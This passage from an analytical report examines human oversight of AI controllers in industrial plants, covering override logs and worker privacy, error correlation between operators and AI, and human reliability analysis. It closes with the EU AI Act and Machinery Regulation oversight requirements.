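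People may distrust software partly because it removes the context of an action. Drawing on a three-round survey of 435 European online workers, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* that this loss of context helps to explain whether workers comply with monitoring, alter it or resist it. The same complaint would apply to an override log that lists Anna's ten interventions but not the start-ups that made them necessary.

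Some factory operators want monitoring for safety. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Ethical AI-Enabled Human-Robot Interaction in Manufacturing* (Bathaei Javareshk, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops about lifting and handling powder with six operators at a beverage producer, and interviews with five operators and a safety manager. Operators asked for air-quality sensors, cameras that would let them follow the work without standing beside it, and cameras and object detectors to keep people away from robots and forklifts. The paper also reports privacy as a concern, but the operators' quoted remarks are about safety. The interview questions concerned a system that monitors robotic activity, so the answers provide little evidence about how these operators would feel if cameras timed their breaks. The study involved only six operators at one company, so it cannot show how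 many workers want monitoring for safety.

### From a counted override to a missed fault

Operators who fear that managers count their overrides might override the AI less often, follow it because doing so is easier to defend, avoid using it, or stop reporting near misses. Any of these could weaken oversight. Researchers have measured related behaviour in other settings, but applying their results to control rooms requires inference at every step.

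The incentive is easy to calculate. At the costs assumed earlier for a stop and an accident, the plant wants operators to stop the AI whenever the chance of an accident is above one in 1,000. Now suppose that an operator expects a reprimand for a needless stop, and that being blamed for an accident would be 20 times as bad for them. If they consider only their own interests, they will stop the AI when

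p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1

where p is the chance of an accident. This gives a threshold of one in 21, or about 5%. An operator who sees a 1% chance of an accident would then let the AI continue, although that chance is ten times the level at which the plant would want a stop. The threshold rises further if the operator expects less blame for an accident that the AI caused. Most operators also care about their colleagues' lives, of course, so the calculation exaggerates how they would behave.

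Evidence from professional tennis suggests that being checked changes which mistakes people make. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' calls in 109 men's matches before players could challenge them and 589 matches afterwards. A camera system called Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed in both periods. Once players could demand a public check, officials called more close balls in. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside it. Overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not clearly change.

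Officials became less willing to make "out" calls, which interrupt play. Almog and colleagues favour the explanation that a mistaken "out" call stops the rally and the umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it, which may cause a dispute. An operator who stops the AI also interrupts production, and everyone can see the loss, while a failure to stop it usually has no visible consequence. It is reasonable to infer that counting needless stops would make operators stop the AI less often, but the study was of tennis officials who were under public review and received no AI recommendations.

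Evidence on defensive following is mixed. Almog and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in which a lenient recommendation influenced judges even when the information about risk was the same. This is consistent with judges using the recommendation to protect their reputations. But in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), people followed AI less when others could see how much they relied on it.

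Almog hired 450 freelance workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide which 30% were offered a second job at double the pay. Workers switched from their own answer to the AI's in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could also see how often they switched. Accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge only expected accuracy. The effect persisted when workers were told that the evaluator had been assured of their good record. When the workers themselves acted as evaluators, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, so they had some reason to fear that switching would count against them.

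This result contradicts the prediction that monitored people will defer to the AI to avoid blame. In Almog's experiment, heavy reliance on AI suggested a lack of confidence in one's own judgement. In a plant where managers regard overrides as disobedience, it may look like good discipline. Whether monitoring makes operators rely on AI more or less probably depends on what behaviour the employer records and what people think that behaviour signals, so a plant cannot assume that making behaviour visible will improve it. If managers praise independence, operators might override a good controller to look competent.

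The evidence that people avoid tools that expose them is also indirect. Almog cites a study of taxi firms in Senegal, which adopted digital payments more slowly because the payments made data visible. By analogy, an operator might run the reactor by hand to avoid creating a record of disagreements with the AI. That would preserve some manual skill, but engineers would have less information about the AI, and the plant would lose the AI's benefits.

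Underreporting of near misses is the least certain of these effects and potentially the most harmful. Bernstein observed workers hiding useful methods and leaving suggestion boxes empty, so they might plausibly hide mistakes too, but the study did not measure near-miss reports. If operators report only 10 of 50 near misses a year because they fear the log, engineers may never learn of a fault pattern that appears in two of the 50.

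A plant could test whether naming operators in override reports makes their oversight worse. It could choose half of its crews at random, remove names from their reports for three months, and then have an instructor introduce the same simulated faults for all crews. If the unnamed crews stop a failing controller sooner without stopping a good one more often, naming operators was harming oversight.

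### When a record protects the operator

Without a record, the last person to touch the controls may get the blame by default. In the case of the fouled exchanger, a full log would show that the AI had concealed the trend for 60 days and that the operator then had only seven minutes to act. A union representative defending that operator would want more data.

Monitoring can also detect danger that the worker does not notice. A location tag may help rescuers find someone after a gas leak, and Siegel and colleagues mention tags used only to locate employees after an accident. People are often poor judges of their own tiredness, so a fatigue detector might prompt them to take a break before they make a mistake.

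Such a detector can be accurate enough to protect operators but far too inaccurate to judge them. Suppose operators are dangerously tired during 5% of working hours, and a detector flags 90% of those hours and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 hours it produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If each alarm leads to a ten-minute break with a colleague covering the desk, the false alarms add about 16 hours of breaks in total, which many plants would accept. If each alarm goes into a personnel file, about two-thirds of the entries will be wrong.

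### Limits on who sees what

The conflict is hard to remove because safety investigators sometimes need the name of the person at the controls. But a plant can restrict who gets that name, when, and for what purpose.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separating safety logs from personnel files | Using overrides in appraisals | Managers who take part in an investigation still learn the names |
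| Reporting by team | Ranking individuals | Hides one person's need for training, and fails if the team has one member |
| Processing on the device | Reusing images or heart data | Nobody can check a disputed alarm against the original data |
| Short retention | Searching old records for a reason to dismiss someone | Slow faults and late complaints may outlast the record |
| Workers' access to their data | Judging people on errors or missing context | Does not restrict what the employer does |
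| Agreed limits on use | Introducing new uses without discussion | Depends on enforcement |

Keeping operators' names separate from the override logs does the most to resolve the conflict over those logs. The process engineer receives every override with its time, the state of the plant and the operator's reason, but with a code in place of the name. The engineer can still see from the codes whether a few people account for most of the overrides. A safety investigator can match codes to names after an incident that meets a written definition, and the system records each time anyone does so. The arrangement needs an exception for deliberate sabotage, which should be narrow, or managers will describe ordinary disagreements as misconduct.

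Replacing operators' names with codes protects them less than it seems to. Anyone with the shift roster can work out who was on duty at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, so routine reports to engineers may need to give the week instead of the exact time. Team totals can also reveal what one person did. If Ben and Anna made 14 overrides between them and Ben knows he made 2, he can work out that Anna made 12. A plant could publish totals only for groups of, say, eight or more people, which on a small site may mean combining several shifts.

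Some research supports reporting by team. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI risks at work, lists collective instead of individual monitoring among the protections against systems that read workers' emotions. The curtained lines in Bernstein's factory still had output figures, but individuals had more privacy. But a team figure would not identify an operator who needs help, so an operator's trainer could see individual results from simulator drills, where the purpose is learning and the plant is not at risk.

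Processing on the device suits cameras and wearables better than control logs. A camera near a robot can detect a person, stop the robot and delete the image within seconds. A watch can prompt its wearer to rest without sending their heart rate to anyone. Accident investigators need the original control log as evidence, so keeping only a summary would defeat the log's purpose. As a compromise, a camera can hold only the last ten minutes of footage and save it only when an emergency stop or safety trip occurs.

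The plant should keep process data longer than records that identify operators. The exchanger took 60 days to foul, so a log that erased valve positions after 30 days would have lost half the evidence, but nobody needed to know who was on duty on day 12. The plant could keep process data for years and delete the key that links codes to names after 60 or 90 days, unless an incident or complaint requires keeping it longer. Operators need a say in this, since early deletion could remove evidence that clears them.

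Operators should be able to see their data when they choose to, so that they can correct the record while they still remember what happened. Anna, for example, could add that maintenance staff were about to close a cooling line. This would restore the context whose loss van Zoonen and colleagues consider important. Sending each operator a daily score is different, and would resemble the feedback that was associated with more stress in Siegel and colleagues' analysis.

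The other measures depend on agreed limits on use, because an employer that controls the software can reverse a technical setting. An agreement with workers' representatives could prohibit the use of override counts in appraisals, pay and dismissal decisions, list every permitted use of the records, and require a new agreement before anyone trains a robot on recordings of staff. It would also need a consequence for breaches, such as excluding improperly obtained data from disciplinary hearings. The law also sets some limits, but an agreement can be more specific about a particular control room.

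Telling workers exactly what a device collects can also remove unfounded fears. *Lessons Learned on the Use of Wearables in Tracking Health Indicators* reports that in a study of North Carolina farmworkers, 11 participants (about 41%) worried that a fitness tracker would reveal their location. The researchers explained that they would not use its GPS or download location data, and this settled the concern for everyone. But the researchers had no power to dismiss these workers. An employer making the same promise would be more convincing if it bought a device without GPS.

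The review of AI risks also recommends proven sensors, voluntary participation, secure storage and an end to data collection outside the workplace. Voluntary participation is difficult to guarantee when the person asking also decides on promotions. A plant can make refusal easier by letting operators collect and return wearables without their manager knowing who took one. The override log cannot be voluntary, because a missing entry could hide the cause of an accident. Operators therefore have to be protected by restrictions on how the log is used.

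## How reliable people and AI are together

An anonymous override log can still show how often the operator was right, how often the AI was right and how often both were wrong. Engineers need all three figures because adding a good supervisor to a good controller doesn't always make a plant safer. The effect on safety depends on whether the two make the same mistakes and which one makes the final decision.

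### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose an operator and an AI both look for hazards, and a warning from either stops the plant. The operator misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20% for the operator alone.

In practice, both may tend to miss the same hazards, which makes the correlation ρ between their errors positive. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the general formula. If the miss rates are h and m, the chance that both miss is

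hm + ρ √(h(1 − h) · m(1 − m))

If an operator misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, the probability that both miss a hazard is 0.06 + 0.183ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0.5, both miss about 15% of hazards, so the AI catches only a quarter of the hazards the operator misses. At ρ of about 0.76, it catches none of them.

A shared sensor can produce a correlation of 0.5 even if neither checker knows what the other thinks. Suppose four-fifths of hazards show up clearly on the instruments, and the operator misses 5% of these and the AI 15%. In the remaining fifth, a faulty thermometer conceals the hazard, and the operator misses 80% and the AI 90%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but both miss

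0.8 × 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.15

Shared displays have a similar effect. If software replaces a drifting sensor's reading with an estimate, the operator and the AI both act on the estimate. An AI trained on operators' past decisions may also learn to overlook what they overlooked. Automation bias increases the correlation further, because an operator who accepts a false all-clear repeats the AI's mistake. As with duplicate sensors, the defence is to use different sources of information. An operator who checks the flow of cooling water is a better second checker than one who reads the AI's screen.

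*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such errors overlap. In the study, 416 paid raters judged 3,957 items, for example deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation between people's errors and a language model's was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two language models. At the miss rates above, a correlation of 0.41 means that an operator and an AI would both miss 13.5% of hazards. Replacing the operator with a second, equally accurate AI would raise that to 17%, because the correlation would be 0.60. This is a reason to keep a person even where another model would be as accurate, although none of the tasks involved running a plant.

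The overlap was greater when people had the model's help. On items the model got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time unaided, but 20.6% when they saw the model's three best answers. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on items the model got right. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop. Still, plant managers who measured only overall accuracy would not notice that operators were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

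When people and a model make different errors, combining them helps only if somebody can tell which one is right. In the same study, always choosing correctly between the unaided people and the model would have given the right answer 78.0% of the time, against 65.3% for the model alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings, and even the best rule for choosing between the two sources in each combination did slightly worse on average than the better source alone. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on error correlation that a human-AI pair must meet to outperform its better member, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them.

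Guo and colleagues go further and argue that above a threshold correlation, no rule based on confidence can beat the better member of the pair. The threshold they published applies only when both members are right about half the time. For the operator and AI described above, it is about 1.5. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the threshold sets no limit for this pair.

### Testing the argument for joint reliability

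In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that safety tests should measure the person and the AI together. The paper responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged current models unsafe for laboratory use because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that an AI that catches two in three hazards can still be valuable if it catches some that a tired researcher misses.

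In a table of examples, Radpour multiplies the two miss rates, which assumes that the errors are independent. The last column below shows each example recalculated with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors.

| Example | Person alone misses | Both miss, as published | Both miss at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert person, AI that finds 60% | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| Alert person, AI that finds 70% | 20% | 6% | 15% |
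| Tired person, AI that finds 70% | 50% | 15% | 26% |

The general argument still holds, because the AI helps in every row, most of all when the person is tired. But the benefit is smaller, falling from 12 percentage points to about two in the first row. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, but asserts that an advisory system's errors remain "largely uncorrelated" with human lapses of attention. Radpour does not measure this, and Shi and colleagues' results are evidence against assuming it.

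The multiplication also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. If the operator in the second row acts on only half of them, the joint miss rate rises from 6% to 13%, even if the errors are independent. False alarms make operators less likely to act on correct warnings, because people learn to ignore a system that is often wrong.

The third assumption is that people look just as carefully when an AI helps them. If the operator relaxes and misses 40% of hazards instead of 20%, and the correlation is 0.5, then 23% of hazards get past both the operator and the AI. The plant is then less safe than with the operator alone, who missed 20%. Radpour is right about what to measure, but the published figures are closer to a best case than a forecast.

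### A supervisor with the last word

Many plants give the operator the power to reject the AI's decision, so a correct AI no longer protects the plant from a mistaken operator. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. The operator corrects 30 of these but also overrides 38 good decisions. The pair makes

50 − 30 + 38 = 58 errors

which is eight more than the AI would have made alone.

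More generally, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and w the share of its good decisions that the operator wrongly overrides. The pair's error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if

e · c > (1 − e) · w

In other words, more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example, 30 of the 68 overrides (44%) are right. An operator who corrects 60% of the errors must override no more than 3.2% of the good decisions. If the AI improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, that limit falls to 0.6%. The formula also assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong setting always chooses a right one, but in a plant the operator may choose another wrong setting.

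An error count gives a missed danger and a needless stop equal weight. Suppose the AI's 50 errors are all missed dangers, the operator's 38 wrong overrides are all needless stops, and a missed danger does as much harm as 100 needless stops. The AI alone would do as much harm as 5,000 needless stops. With the operator, 20 missed dangers remain and 38 needless stops are added, so the harm falls to 20 × 100 + 38 = 2,038. The pair makes more errors than the AI alone (58 rather than 50) but does less than half the harm. When errors are weighted by harm, as in the decision to stop the AI, overriding is worthwhile if more than about 1% of overrides are right, rather than more than 50%.

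Operators can also reduce the number of errors while raising their total cost. Suppose another AI makes 50 needless stops and no other errors. The operator cancels 40 of them, but also one necessary stop. Errors fall from 50 to 11, but their cost rises from 50 to 110. A plant therefore needs separate counts of dangers missed, dangers caught, needless stops and good decisions the operator left alone. Liveline's 23% override figure does not provide these counts.

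### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

An experiment with factory workers can be used to test the override condition. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defective boards. The final sample was 48 people with an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes, a picture of a faultless board for comparison and, for each image, a quality score from 0 to 100 given by the AI.

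Workers assigned to the "black box" condition saw only the score. The others also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where on the board the AI had detected a possible defect. The scores were identical in both conditions, and the heatmap did not slow workers down.

Workers who saw only the score overruled 6.5% of the AI's correct assessments, compared with 1.4% for those who also saw heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues describe this as 3.6 times more likely, which means about 4.6 times as often. A second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The published accuracies correspond to the following average numbers of errors.

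| Who decided | Missed defects or lesions | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Circuit boards** (28 defective, 172 good) | | | |
| AI alone | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Workers with score | 5.0 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| **Chest X-rays** (7 with lesions, 43 without) | | | |
| AI alone | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Radiologists with score | 0.7 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
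| Radiologists with score and heatmap | 0.7 | 9.8 | 10.5 |

The factory results fit the condition. The AI was wrong on five boards. Workers who saw only the score corrected an average of 4.3 of these errors but overruled about 12.7 correct assessments, so they did worse than the AI. Workers with heatmaps corrected 4.8 errors and overruled 2.7 correct assessments, so they did better than the AI.

A heatmap probably helped because workers could check it, as operators can check a valve position against last month's. If the heatmap highlighted one corner of a board, they could compare that corner with the reference picture and see whether a component was missing, but they had no such way to check a score of 62.

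Even with heatmaps, the workers did not find more defects than the AI would have found alone. They corrected nearly all of its mistakes, so the two defects they missed must mostly have been ones the AI had flagged but they approved. If the factory had rejected every board that either the worker or the AI considered defective, then by these figures it would have missed fewer than 0.2 defects and wrongly rejected three or four good boards. Senoner and colleagues did not test that rule, and workers might inspect less carefully if they knew about it. But where a missed defect is expensive, letting either the worker or the AI reject a board looks better than leaving the final decision to the worker.

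On the X-rays, radiologists with heatmaps made twice as many errors as the AI but missed only a third as many lesions, so the type of error matters as well as the number. With heatmaps, radiologists followed more of the AI's correct assessments, but they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7% without heatmaps. Explanations can therefore make people more willing to follow an AI without making them better at recognising its mistakes.

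Neither experiment included people working without AI, so neither can show how much the AI helped. Fourteen percent of the boards were defective, a higher share than workers would normally see, and inspecting a still image is easier than diagnosing a reactor that is heating up. Senoner also has a commercial interest as chief executive of EthonAI, an industrial AI company (Senoner and Feuerriegel, *Augmented intelligence*).

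### What the wider experiments found

The average result across many experiments is less favourable than the factory result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

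Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pairs did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. At recognising birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. A likely reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems analysed, so the override condition applies directly.

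In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) now uses AI agents to find studies, extract their results and update the averages. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second average comes from only 171 results, because most of the studies didn't test the AI by itself.

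The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, but in the 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. These associations are exploratory, and studies that offered explanations may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have made undetected mistakes, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand.

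The shortfall may also be slightly overstated, because pairs are compared with the better of two measured scores, and the better score tends to be partly due to luck. This bias is unlikely to explain the large difference between cases where people were stronger and cases where the AI was stronger.

In routine operation, if a learned controller holds a column's level better than operators do, asking them to approve every valve movement will probably make control worse. These experiments provide much less evidence about rare emergencies, where the person may know something the AI doesn't and one missed danger outweighs hundreds of needless stops. A company may also need a person in charge for legal or safety reasons, and what matters then is whether the AI helps that person.

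### The usual credit for answering an alarm

Long before plants used learned controllers, safety engineers used human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that someone would fail at a defined task. In methods such as THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), analysts divide the task into steps, give each a basic error probability and multiply it by factors for conditions such as stress, time pressure and the quality of procedures.

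Take an operator who must answer a high-temperature alarm. Suppose the basic chance of missing the alarm is 1%, and the chance of a wrong diagnosis is also 1%. If the analyst multiplies the second figure by 5 for time pressure and by 2 for a confusing display, it becomes 10%. With a 0.5% chance of choosing the wrong valve, the overall probability of failure is

1 − (0.99 × 0.90 × 0.995) ≈ 0.11

These inputs are invented, but the result is close to the figure that plants commonly use. Guidance from HSE, the British health and safety regulator, gives 1 in 10 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action when it is needed. It allows 1 in 100 at best, and only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them.

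Engineers use such figures in layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. If the AI lets the reactor overheat once a year, the operator fails one time in ten and the trip fails on 0.5% of demands, an accident follows about once in 2,000 years. The factor of ten for the operator is called a credit. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, lists independence among the rules that guard against double-counting protection. If the alarm uses the frozen thermometer that misled the AI, the operator gets no warning, so the credit no longer applies and the estimate for that fault becomes one accident in 200 years.

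The operator also needs enough time to respond. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding, from response times and working conditions, whether to give the operator one credit; it does not cover two credits. The supervisor of the fouled heat exchanger would get no credit, because the supervisor needed 12 minutes and the process safety time was ten.

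HSE's conditions make it difficult for a supplier to argue that AI advice makes operators reliable enough for the 1-in-100 figure. To claim better than 1 in 10, the plant must treat the alarm system and the operator as a safety-related system, and supporting software needs a matching safety integrity level. The response to such an alarm must also be "simple, obvious and invariant", which a suggested setting is not if it keeps changing, as it did for students in the formaldehyde simulator.

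### When the AI changes the task

Human reliability analysis was uncertain even before AI. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* warns that these assessments need experts to apply them and are subject to user error. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies scarce data and reliance on expert judgement as lasting problems.

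The best check on predictions of human reliability is to compare them with the behaviour of real crews. In 2014 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the conclusions of an international study that made this comparison in the Halden simulator in Norway. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the predictions were too low in one case and too high in another. The spread was "close to three digits", which probably means a factor of almost 1,000. Results also depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience. An estimate of 1 in 10 for an operator is therefore a convention supported by judgement rather than a measurement.

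An operator with an AI adviser must respond to a high temperature and also decide whether a plausible recommendation is wrong. Better data on the task without AI cannot solve this added problem. *NuHF Claw* (2026) notes that early methods were designed for analogue control rooms and that methods have not kept pace with digital ones. *InSight-R* (2025) adds that current methods rarely assess complex interfaces rigorously and struggle with tasks that change as events unfold.

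An operator's chance of misjudging an AI's recommendation depends on the AI. An operator who sees a wrong recommendation every day will probably check more carefully than one who sees one every five years. The override condition also requires two error rates, one for how often the operator accepts wrong decisions and one for how often the operator rejects good ones. Retraining the AI can change both. An analyst who then multiplies the old operator error rate by the AI's failure rate assumes that the operator's task has stayed the same and that the operator's errors are independent of the AI's.

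### Simulated crews and real operators

Some researchers propose replacing fixed error probabilities with simulated people. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built control-room crews from three language-model agents, each with a role and a rank. The crews worked through the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986) as the software fed them events from the historical timeline. Another agent scored the conversation on measures such as how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how often members suppressed their doubts.

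This addresses a weakness in most established methods, which analyse one operator at a time and pay little attention to how a junior operator's doubts can fail to influence the crew. The main result also looks impressive, because in the runs that met every criterion, the simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, close to the historical 138 minutes.

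However, a hidden moderator steered the agents towards that record. When an agent diagnosed the problem too early, or challenged a superior who had gone unchallenged in 1979, the moderator privately told it to change its behaviour. The paper reports that without this guidance the agents tended to recover too soon. The 134.8 minutes therefore partly reflects an outcome the designers already knew. The model may also have learned about both accidents from its training data.

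Even with this help, only 43.5% of valid Three Mile Island runs and 52.6% of valid Chernobyl runs met all the criteria. Every failure was on one measure, the rate of incorrect procedures, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers attribute this to unreliable scoring and consider the simulated behaviour sound, but they tested no real operators. The moderator's interventions suggest that unguided simulated crews would be more rational than real ones, so a plant that relied on these simulations could underestimate human error.

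*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) presents a method for mapping each point where a person and an AI exchange information and identifying how that exchange could fail. In its invented air-traffic example, a controller cannot understand a recommended landing order in time and may ignore the AI or follow it blindly. The method could help engineers find failures to test, but it does not estimate how often they happen, and Larwood and colleagues did not check it against real controllers.

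To test either proposal convincingly, researchers would need to predict how crews will perform in new scenarios and then compare the predictions with how licensed operators perform in a simulator, as in the Halden study. The scenarios should include wrong advice from the AI as well as plant faults.

A plant could run a simpler version to measure its own joint reliability. Suppose instructors insert 100 hazards into simulator sessions over a year and record whether the operator, the AI or both miss each one. If both miss 15, the true rate of joint misses is probably between 9% and 23%, and the plant can rule out the 6% predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. The sessions should also include periods with no hazard, so that instructors can count needless stops. A hundred trials are too few to measure failures that happen once in 1,000 demands, but enough to show whether the operator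 and the AI tend to miss the same hazards.

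## What the law requires: control over the machine and limits on watching the worker

The European Union regulates how companies design AI, how they use it and what they record about their staff, but no European law sets a maximum rate at which an operator and an AI may together miss hazards. The EU's main instrument is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and most of its obligations concern "high-risk" systems. The company that develops such a system and supplies it under its own name is the provider, and the plant that uses it is the deployer. As of December 2026, the obligations for high-risk systems do not yet apply to either.

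### Five abilities and no time limit

Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee it must be able to:

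- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last of these requires more than a power switch, because some plants need a fallback controller to reach a safe state.

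The list contains no time limit. The supervisor of the fouled heat exchanger could have had all five abilities and still needed 12 minutes when the process safety time was ten. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system under those conditions. The supplier could reply that the stop button worked and that Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a continuing challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough. The provision on automation bias is especially weak because people who know about the bias can still have it.

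The deployer has its own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (see the reference page *EU AI Act human oversight*). If operators at a European plant had to telephone for permission to stop a high-risk AI, as some did at Yokkaichi, they would arguably lack the necessary authority.

### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act from 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, redefined "safety component" and changed how the Act applies to machinery.

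A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law, if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product requires a conformity assessment by a third party, usually an officially designated testing organisation called a notified body. The second is through Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes employment and critical infrastructure. The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

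Systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A supplier that sells the first copy of a furnace controller in July 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a controller that its supplier retrains every few weeks would lose the exemption almost immediately instead of keeping it for years.

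The new definition of "safety component" is narrower, but less so than it first appears. It covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks, such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control, but the next paragraph includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A controller used only to save steam is therefore still a safety component if its failure could burst a vessel.

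The European Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, discuss AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion.

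The change for machinery is larger. The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under Section A, but little of the Act applies to those under Section B beyond the classification rule, an article on real-world testing and some final provisions. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules adopted under powers granted by Parliament and the Council). The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

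### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027 and includes rules for machines that learn. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. Software that performs a safety function must also allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year.

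Manufacturers cannot certify the most sensitive of these systems themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that a third party must assess. Two of them involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines that contain such systems.

Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation has no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", and argues that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. The definition matters because many learned systems stop learning before they enter service. For example, a camera system whose neural network is frozen at the factory does not evolve in the ordinary sense, although its behaviour came from training. If the term covered only systems that continue to learn, a manufacturer could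 avoid compulsory assessment by freezing the network, even if nobody could predict its mistakes. A cautious manufacturer would therefore assume that frozen networks are covered.

### Four systems under the rules

The table applies the rules to four systems. The last column shows when the AI Act's oversight requirements would take effect if the system is high-risk.

| System | Route | High-risk? | Oversight requirements |
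|---|---|---|---|
| Camera AI that stops a robot when someone enters its cell | Machinery law | Yes, if the AI counts as self-evolving | Through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |
| AI that balances a gas network | Critical infrastructure | Probably, if it acts by itself | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
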